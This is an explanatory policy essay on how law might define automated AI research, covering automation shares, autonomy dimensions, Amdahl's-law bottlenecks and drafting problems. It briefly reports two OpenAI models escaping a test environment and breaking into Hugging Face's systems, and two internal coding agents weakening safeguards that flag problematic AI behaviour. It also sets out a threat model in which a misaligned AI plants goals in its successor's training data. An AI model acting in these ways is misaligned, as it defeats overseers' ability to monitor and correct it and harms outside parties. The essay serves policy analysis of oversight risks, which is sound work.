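# Defining automated AI research and development: partial automation, full autonomy and the law

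## What is automated AI research, and why define it in law?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. The term covers cases ranging from a programmer who accepts a few lines of code from a chatbot to a research operation that runs without people, in which AI would choose the questions, carry out the experiments and train an improved model. No company has built such an operation. Much of the literature calls the subject "AI R&D automation", where R&D stands for research and development.

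In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone built a machine smarter than people. Lawmakers now have a practical reason to care, because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are handing some of their own research to those models and intend to hand over more. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the report, some observers see the start of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see something closer to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

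### Building a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with ideas for changes that might improve it, such as a different mix of training text. Researchers have to decide which ideas are worth testing, and people in the field call skill at this choice "research taste".

Developers next gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and balance the topics. They also use synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. Meanwhile, engineers turn ideas into code. Researchers then run experiments, often on a small scale because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field. They study the results and use them to revise their ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide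 this cycle into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

The main training run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model works through billions or trillions of examples and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with evaluation until the model meets their specifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing power when models are used. A law that covered only pre-training would therefore miss much of the work that improves models.

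Release is the last stage, when the developer combines the model with an interface, safety filters and other software and offers it to customers. By then, the company's staff have often been using the model for research for months. During this internal deployment, they use the finished model to help build the next one.

Authors differ even on what counts as "AI research." Toner and colleagues include any scientific or engineering work that improves AI capabilities, such as designing better chips, so a law that used their definition would regulate chip designers. Chan and colleagues also include research on safety and security, so a law based on their definition would regulate safety researchers.

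### Automation, autonomy, acceleration and recursive self-improvement

These four are related, but a company can have a lot of one and little of another. Public debate often treats them as the same thing.

Research is automated to the extent that AI carries out its tasks. A developer could give nearly all its programming to AI and still have people choose every experiment.

Autonomy concerns how much the AI depends on people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. On the scale Anthropic used, AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Because the person can do all of this without understanding the work, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes, the presence of a human supervisor is poor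 evidence that anyone is in control.

Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI doing research work. Toner and colleagues define automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. By that definition, a coding tool that slows programmers down, as one study they cite found in some cases, is not automation. Automating a task may also speed up the whole project very little. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project finishes at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Acceleration can also happen with people still in charge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a future in which people continue to set research directions while efficiency gains compound.

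Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Companies disagree about how much of the cycle must be autonomous for the name to apply, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic alone has used the phrase in two ways. Favaro and Clark reserved it for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), applied it to any use of AI models to improve the next generation and called the autonomous version "full RSI". Recursive self-improvement is hypothetical under the first definition but has gone on for years under the second. If a statute used the phrase without defining it, a court would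 have to choose between these meanings.

A mathematical measure can also separate ordinary acceleration from acceleration that sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number", much like the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It compares the extra research productivity from an improvement in AI with the growing difficulty of further progress. In a simplified case, an advance raises research productivity by 10%. If the number is 0.5, the advance leads to further gains of 5%, then 2.5%, and all the gains add up to about 20% before they die out. If the number is 1.2, the later gains are 12%, then 14.4%, and they keep growing for as long as the number stays above 1. The point at which the number passes 1 depends on the whole research system and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so a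 test of a single model could not locate it.

Evidence about one of the four therefore settles little about the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about existing research systems, which show that AI can assist research but not that the assistance reinforces itself or can continue without people.

### What a legal definition does

Researchers can use loose terms. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds for dangerous automation and described them as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A definition in a statute does trigger action, because it determines who has to comply, when a duty begins and what the law forbids.

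It is hard to define who has to comply because much of the relevant activity never reaches a customer. Toner and colleagues warn that the European Union's AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and only outside the EU. A definition based on placing a product on the market would leave out the laboratory where the research happens, while one based on the use of AI in research would bring in universities and small software firms.

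Clymer and colleagues' first threshold is a sensible and clear description of dependence on AI, but it would be hard to enforce as the point at which a legal duty begins. In their definition, AI agents automate most of a company's research when losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. No company is going to test this by experiment, so a regulator would have to rely on estimates of two losses that have not occurred.

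Policymakers must also decide what the rule requires. Chan and colleagues mention reporting requirements and minimum levels of human involvement as choices they may face. A group of international scientists went further in 2024 and called for a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues observe that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Explicit approval may not be meaningful if, for example, one employee approves a thousand experiments in an afternoon.

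A definition that works in one kind of rule can fail in another. A broad definition does little damage if the only consequence is an annual report, but it would stop ordinary engineering if used in a ban. Favaro and Clark add that the terms of a pause in development must specify what lifts it and who adjudicates.

### Two routes to harm

The case for regulating automated AI research rests on two worries. The first is that dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, leaving governments and companies less time to notice a new ability, such as designing a virus or breaking into computer networks, and to prepare a defence. Clymer and colleagues call this "adaptation lag". The lag would be worse if companies kept the fastest-improving models internal, since outsiders cannot respond to something they have not seen.

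The second worry is that human oversight could weaken, even if research does not speed up. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Both can decline as AI takes over the work. Researchers who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while the volume of work to check grows. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could exploit the weaker oversight, for example by planting those goals in the synthetic data that trains its successor. Clymer and colleagues present such sabotage as a possible threat.

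A rule that addresses one worry can fail to address the other. Limiting the speed of progress does not make people understand the research, and requiring a person to approve each step may leave progress very fast. Automation also does not always weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, that companies can monitor them continuously in ways people would not accept for themselves, and that AI could free researchers to spend more time on checking.

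A badly drafted rule would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing the growth of capabilities, yet believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A general limit on AI-run experiments would also restrict safety research. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents did far better than two human researchers on a problem in supervising strong models with weaker ones, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives the example of a cruder measure, a proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow research but also reduce the computing power available to run existing models.

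### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the US government. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures by August 2. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The letter came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

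The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down. They argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the means of slowing down together have to exist beforehand.

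The signatories defined neither "automated AI development" nor "pace". Within a few sentences they also wrote of "automating AI research", "capability development" and "frontier-wide progress". These are different things. For instance, frontier progress can come from human researchers with more chips, and it is unclear whether the tools would apply to that. Readers have interpreted the terms differently. IFP restates the first claim as being close to *fully* automating research, though the signatories did not use the word "fully". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition does not depend on automation, so it would cover a sufficiently capable model that people had built entirely by hand. IFP would instead direct pacing at particular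 research activities that pose severe risks.

The vagueness helped the letter gather signatures from people who disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the ambiguity as deliberate and correct for this kind of document. That seems right for a petition, but if a statute had the same gaps, companies would be unable to tell whether they were breaking it.

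### The drafting problem

Broad wording would fill the gaps, but it would also cover routine uses of AI. Toner and colleagues' definition, any use of AI that accelerates AI research, is reasonable for a workshop, but a prohibition based on it would cover every frontier developer today and any academic group whose coding assistant saves it time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models for "mundane and unremarkable" jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants "a principled way to draw a line" between those jobs and a model that builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

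Drafters could go to the other extreme and regulate only that last case. Such a law would leave routine work unregulated, but it might never apply, since a company could avoid it by keeping one employee to sign off on the results. It might also apply too late. Toner and colleagues expect little data on the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as setting research strategy, until shortly before full automation. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If a duty began only when AI could build its own successor, companies would need to have started preparing two years earlier.

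## Which parts of AI research do AI systems already do?

AI systems now take part in every phase of AI research, though their share ranges from most of the coding to very little of the high-level planning. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, the nonprofit Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks that a frontier company performs and grouped them into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. OpenAI used these categories to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents, programs in which a model works through a task by running commands and reading what comes back. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, shows growth in every category between January and August. In January the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they also gave far more technical help and monitored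 far more training runs, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of their output.

That method probably understates planning, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

A statute written to cover "AI used to improve AI" would apply to nearly all of the uses described below, some of which are older than ChatGPT.

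### Synthetic data

Developers have AI models generate training examples, known as synthetic data. They then test the examples, remove the bad ones, and train a model on the rest. To teach mathematics, for example, engineers collect problems with known answers and have an existing model write perhaps sixteen solutions to each. A short program compares each final answer with the known one, and the engineers discard the solutions that fail, along with duplicates and garbled text. For programming problems, they run the code against tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek produced about 600,000 reasoning examples in roughly this way for R1, a model it released in January 2025.

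The check matters because a model gains little from training on text it could already write. While building the Llama 3 models in 2024, Meta's researchers found that training the largest one on its own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. They then ran the generated code, showed the model any errors, had it try again and kept only the solutions that passed. About a fifth of those had been wrong at first.

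When a model writes synthetic training examples, it chooses the content of each one, while people choose the skill to teach, the problems, how to check the answers and the proportion of synthetic text in the training mix. Essays have no answer key, so developers often have another model check them. In that case, it is possible that nobody reads the examples or the reasons for keeping them.

Researchers have routinely used AI systems to generate synthetic training data since about 2023. In late 2022, *Self-Instruct* (Wang et al.) used GPT-3 to expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 instructions with answers. A few months later, a Stanford group adapted the method to train a small chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. A law against using AI to improve AI would have applied to that student-scale project as fully as to OpenAI's work.

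### Model feedback as a training signal

A model can also grade answers. The model in training writes two answers to the same request, and a judging model uses a set of written principles to pick the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a "reward model", which gives any answer a numerical score. They then use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

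Hired workers originally made all the comparisons. In December 2022 Anthropic had a model make the comparisons about harmful content, and named the method Constitutional AI after its list of principles. Other developers soon adopted similar methods. People still write the principles, select the requests and test the finished model, but they never see most of the comparisons, so a small bias can spread. If the judging model rates long answers slightly higher, the model in training learns to write long answers to everything.

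Using AI to grade a model's answers may or may not count as "improving" AI, depending on how the drafter defines the word. Constitutional AI trained a model to refuse harmful requests, which made it safer but did little for its capabilities. A ban with no safety exception would force companies to go back to hired graders for that work.

### Data refinement

Developers want to keep the best part of the text they collect from the internet, but running a large model over all of it would cost too much. So they usually have a large model label a sample, then train a small model to predict the labels.

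In a typical case documented in 2024, Hugging Face researchers wanted to select the educational pages from 15 trillion tokens of web text. They had a Llama 3 model rate the educational value of almost half a million pages from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on those ratings, ran it over the whole collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which came to about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on this selection did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the unfiltered text.

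People defined what counts as an educational page and chose the cut-off after trying several. The Llama model used that definition to rate the sample, and the classifier extended its ratings to far more pages, which nobody read.

Developers used classifiers to filter training text before chatbots became popular. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI trained one to recognise text that resembled a few trusted sources and used it to filter a crawl of the web. Around 2023 and 2024, it became common to use large language models to supply the labels for training these classifiers. A classifier of the 2020 type is not much more sophisticated than an email spam filter, but it is AI under most definitions and it improves the resulting model. Companies also use such classifiers to remove private information and weapon-making instructions from training data, so a broad prohibition on automated AI research would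 cover those uses too.

### Code assistance

Code assistance began as autocompletion. GitHub Copilot, built on an OpenAI model, started suggesting lines and functions to programmers in 2021. At Anthropic, by the company's own account, staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors until 2025. Agents then began to write and edit whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had predicted that automation would focus on coding in the near term, and thought that generating ideas would be harder to automate.

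An engineer describes a fault or a new feature to a current agent in ordinary language. The agent searches the company's code for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It then submits the change for review. At Anthropic, a separate copy of Claude reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can add it to the shared code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

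Much of the work that AI systems do in AI research is repair. In a staff survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and to understand existing code. In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when this would usually take two or three days. OpenAI also saw signs that AI was doing more of this work. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

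The agent chooses the method in all of these cases, while people set the goal and approve the result. Checking results properly before approving them is becoming harder. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can read it, and the company describes human review as a new bottleneck.

Sorting these changes by whether they improve AI would be difficult. In one morning, an agent may repair a training cluster, which helps to build the next model, and fix the export button on a company's website, which does not. Some code, such as a library for moving files between computers, is used for both kinds of work.

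### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into production, the software it runs. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic calculates the share by dividing the lines it can trace to Claude by all the lines merged. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include files that other software generates.

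Estimates of how much of Anthropic's code is written by AI depend on which code and whose work is counted. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined an earlier claim of 90% and put the company-wide average closer to 50%, with 90% true only of a minority of teams. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one engineer, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months.

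Even an exact count of AI-written code would be a poor measure of how much of the research AI does. An engineer who writes 100 lines a day might start using an agent and still write 100 lines, while the agent adds 400 lines of testing tools that she would never have had time to build. AI would then write 80% of her code without having taken over any of her previous work. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, have handed over much of their previous work, but they also use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that they would not otherwise have made.

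The number of lines of code is also a poor guide to the code's value. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

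Much of research, such as choosing a question or deciding whether to believe a surprising result, involves no code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore uses a wider measure, and finds that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, added that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research work in August but did none of it fully autonomously. A regulator could thus describe the same company as 80%, 26% or 0% automated, depending on whether it measured lines of code, tasks led by AI or full autonomy.

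OpenAI's data contain a similar gap. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commentary, pointed out that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Limited computing power is a likely reason, since experiments need chips however quickly an agent writes the code.

### Whether the tools make programmers faster

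The best-known controlled evidence on AI coding tools is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from a randomised trial that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with tools from the first half of 2025. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When allowed AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

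In a 2025 METR study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by about a quarter, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them a fifth.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but did not get a usable answer. METR (2026) explained in February that a growing number of developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the results probably understate the speed-up. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticised people who had reported the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and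 25% for the developer who gained the most, but it relied on the same unrepresentative group. More recent evidence suggests a real acceleration at company level, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The first trial is still a reason for caution about people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff and the answers to an OpenAI survey of 101 people. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent to that survey would have given up 40% of their team's staff to use frontier agents for three months. That is close to Clymer and colleagues' threshold of half the technical staff, but it is only a guess about a hypothetical choice.

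### Tuning low-level code

A "kernel" is a short program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A training run repeats that operation an enormous number of times, so a kernel can have a large effect on the cost of AI. AI is well suited to improving kernels because a computer can check whether a new version gives the right answers and measure how long it takes.

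Google DeepMind automated this search with AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025. Engineers supply a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and AlphaEvolve stores the most promising versions as starting points for further changes. The cycle can repeat many times without a person. AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

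Anthropic gives each of its new models a similar exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading them as speed-ups of real training.

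People still choose which code to tune, and they write the correctness checks. A weak check can reward a program that is fast because it skips part of the calculation.

Companies have used AI in this way since about 2025. AlphaEvolve fits the words "AI used to improve AI" very closely, since it used Gemini to make Gemini's training cheaper. It is also one of the narrowest uses, because the system does not choose what the company studies. Engineers have used conventional software to search for faster versions of code since the 1990s, and a rule that covered any system that makes training cheaper would cover that software as well.

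### Running and monitoring experiments

During a long training run, chips can fail, the network can slow down, or the model's error can suddenly rise when it should be falling steadily. Engineers have traditionally taken turns watching for these problems. An agent can now start a run, read its logs at intervals, compare them with those of earlier runs, and either restart a failed job from the last saved copy or alert a person.

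The most detailed public figures on how often such work succeeds come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. It estimated how often the company's coding agents completed researchers' tasks without human intervention. The results differed greatly by type of work, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. One plausible reason is that monitoring often means recognising a familiar fault, while serving code has to stay fast and reliable across thousands of chips.

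OpenAI also grouped tasks by the time it estimated a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Both the task lengths and the outcomes are estimates. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated its methods for the November comparison. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. If they learned over the summer which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not changed.

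The 46% excludes tasks that researchers kept for themselves, so it is not a share of all OpenAI's research. OpenAI also found in its September publication that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

The amount of agent activity is easier to measure. The Rundown AI gives an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per researcher per day in October. That figure is harder to interpret because it includes any time agents spent on hopeless approaches. Agents with access to research systems can also do damage. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour.

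Monitoring by agents became routine only in 2026, and it is a borderline case for the statutory phrase. The agent contributes to an improvement only indirectly, by keeping the run that produces it going. A conventional alarm with fixed rules serves the same purpose, and few legislators would want to regulate one.

### Choosing what to try

People still make most of the choices about which research to pursue. At OpenAI, they set the priorities, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In interviews for the November publication, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", or careless machine output. They said that the ideas they discussed behind the GPT-6 Astra model came from people, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights about pre-training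 for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic tested its models' judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This sample favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made mistakes. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models won only about 20% of the comparisons.

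This is evidence that AI systems are getting better at small, everyday research decisions, but much weaker evidence about their ability to choose a research programme, because a person had already chosen the problem in every session.

### One improvement, from idea to model

Suppose a researcher thinks her company's next model would reason better if it were trained on more web pages with worked mathematical explanations. The table shows how this hypothetical project would proceed at a company that works the way OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026.

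| Step | Done by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the change | Person | The researcher has the idea, perhaps after discussing it with a model |
| Approve a trial | Person | A team leader sets aside chips for it |
| Define a good page | Person | The researcher writes a rating scale from 0 to 5 |
| Label a sample | AI | A large model rates 500,000 pages |
| Score the other pages | AI | An agent writes the code and trains a small classifier, which rates the rest |
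| Write a test | AI, then person | An agent drafts mathematics questions and the researcher checks them |
| Run the experiment | AI | An agent trains two small models, one with the extra pages and one without, and restarts a job that crashes |
| Interpret the result | AI, then person | The agent reports a higher score and the researcher decides whether to believe it |
| Merge the code | AI, then person | An AI reviewer looks for bugs and an engineer approves the change |
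| Add the pages to the main training run | Person | Research leaders weigh the change against competing proposals |
| Watch the main run | AI | An agent checks the logs and alerts an engineer to problems |
| Release the model | Person | Executives decide after safety tests |

AI does most of this project, measured by hours of work. The people involved might spend a few days on it in total, but several of their decisions could have ended it. One of those decisions is how to interpret the result. If the new pages contain the test questions, the higher score doesn't show a real improvement, and the researcher has to consider that possibility or make sure that an agent does.

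The project counts as "AI used to improve AI" if the large model rates any of the pages. The phrase would also have applied in 2020 if the researcher had labelled the pages herself, written all of the code and used AI only for the small classifier, and it would still apply if the company replaced every person in the table with an agent. A regulator who knew only that the company used AI to improve AI could not tell which of these three projects it was running.

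## What separates partial automation from full autonomy?

Fully autonomous AI research would run the whole cycle, from choosing questions to training an improved model, without needing human work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses nearly the same test in its *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, where full automation means that the process needs no human intervention. Under either test, people can be present as long as the process doesn't need them.

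Everything short of full autonomy is partial automation, a category so wide that lawmakers have to break it down before they can use it.

### Six dimensions of autonomy

The most familiar dimension is the share of research tasks that AI covers. Toner and colleagues group these tasks into four levels, roughly from easiest to hardest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The lower levels probably take up most of the hours, so a company could automate nearly all of its working hours while people still made every decision about strategy and leadership.

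Another dimension is how long AI works before a person has to step in. Long unsupervised work can still be narrow, since an agent might spend a week making one kernel faster and be unable to do anything else.

People can also keep the choice of research questions or hand it to AI systems. According to AISI, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, though people still set the priorities. An agent that picks its next experiment has some freedom, but much less than one that could switch from studying mathematics to studying memory.

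People and AI already share the job of judging results. Models grade answers and filter training data, but people still mostly decide whether a surprising research finding is real and whether to build on it.

The cycle closes when an improved model starts work on its successor without waiting for anyone's approval. This depends on permission as well as ability. A company could close the cycle now by letting its agents start training runs without approval, even if the results were poor.

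The last dimension is whether people understand what the process has built. Toner and colleagues write that researchers already struggle to fully understand the outputs of AI systems. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. He could not have built nearly that many himself, and he probably could not study each one closely.

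A company can be far along one of these dimensions and have barely started on another. The table compares two invented developers.

| Dimension | Large developer | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | AI does 95% of the working hours | AI does one task, tuning how a small model trains |
| Longest unsupervised work | Four hours | Two weeks |
| Who chooses the questions | Research leaders | An agent, within the tuning task |
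| Who judges the results | Staff, using summaries written by AI | A scoring program |
| Next round starts without approval | No | Yes |
| People understand the result | Poorly, since few of them read the code | Well, since the changes are short and staff read them afterwards |

It is not obvious whether the small laboratory or the large developer is more autonomous. The laboratory has given up more control, but only over a minor task. The developer's staff approve everything but understand less of what they approve.

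A September 2026 paper by scientists in China, described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, classifies self-improving systems on a single scale from Level 1 to Level 5. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems direct more of it at the higher ones. Legislators could easily write such a scale into a statute, but a regulator would then have to rank the two developers in the table, and any ranking would ignore a difference between them that might matter.

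### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up from automating part of a project, has a short formula. Let p be the share of a project's time taken up by tasks that AI can now complete almost instantly. The other tasks take as long as before, so the project still needs 1 − p of its original time, and the speed-up is at most:

1 / (1 − p)

If the automated tasks used to take up 50% of a project's time, the project can go at most 2 times as fast. At 90% the limit is 10 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the maximum speed by ten, as much as going from 0% to 90%.

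AI also takes some time to do its share. If AI does a fraction p of the work and is s times as fast as people, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). With 90% of the work automated and AI ten times as fast as people, the project goes only about 5.3 times as fast.

These formulas assume a fixed list of tasks. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI reduces 90 of them to almost nothing. If researchers then find that further progress requires 10 days of a new kind of work that only people can do, the project takes 20 days and the speed-up falls from 10 times to 5. Spending 10 days verifying the AI's work would also halve the speed-up.

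The list can shrink too. If 5 of the 10 remaining days went on choosing between ideas, the company might skip the choice and have agents test every idea. The project would then take 5 days, a 20-fold speed-up.

Testing each idea requires a lot of computing power, but the formulas also assume that compute is never short. Suppose instead that people work for 60 of the 100 days and spend the other 40 waiting for experiments to finish on the company's chips. AI that replaced all the human work would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Fully autonomous research could therefore still be fairly slow, unless the AI found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

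OpenAI expects its own bottlenecks to move in this way. According to 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the company's September figures, OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate may take up more of its researchers' time, and that compute may matter more as other limits ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August, but OpenAI did not attribute all of the increase to agents because its chip supply had also grown.

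### Published milestones

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. By an "automated research intern", OpenAI means a system that completes clearly specified research work while people direct it, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern can therefore work on a task for a long time, but somebody else has to define it.

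In March, Arnett (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company planned to build "an autonomous AI research intern". The September definition is less ambitious than this earlier description and omits the word "autonomous". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a 43% probability that OpenAI's announcement satisfied a milestone that did require autonomy. If a legal duty had depended on that milestone, the company and its regulator could have spent months arguing over the word "autonomous".

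The amount of work agents do does not show whether automation is partial or full. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Descriptions of the 2028 goal also differ. Arnett described a fully automated system of many agents that could tackle problems too large for people. In September, OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher that could work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI could meet the September description without reaching full autonomy, so a law that applied only to full autonomy might not cover the system OpenAI has publicly promised to build.

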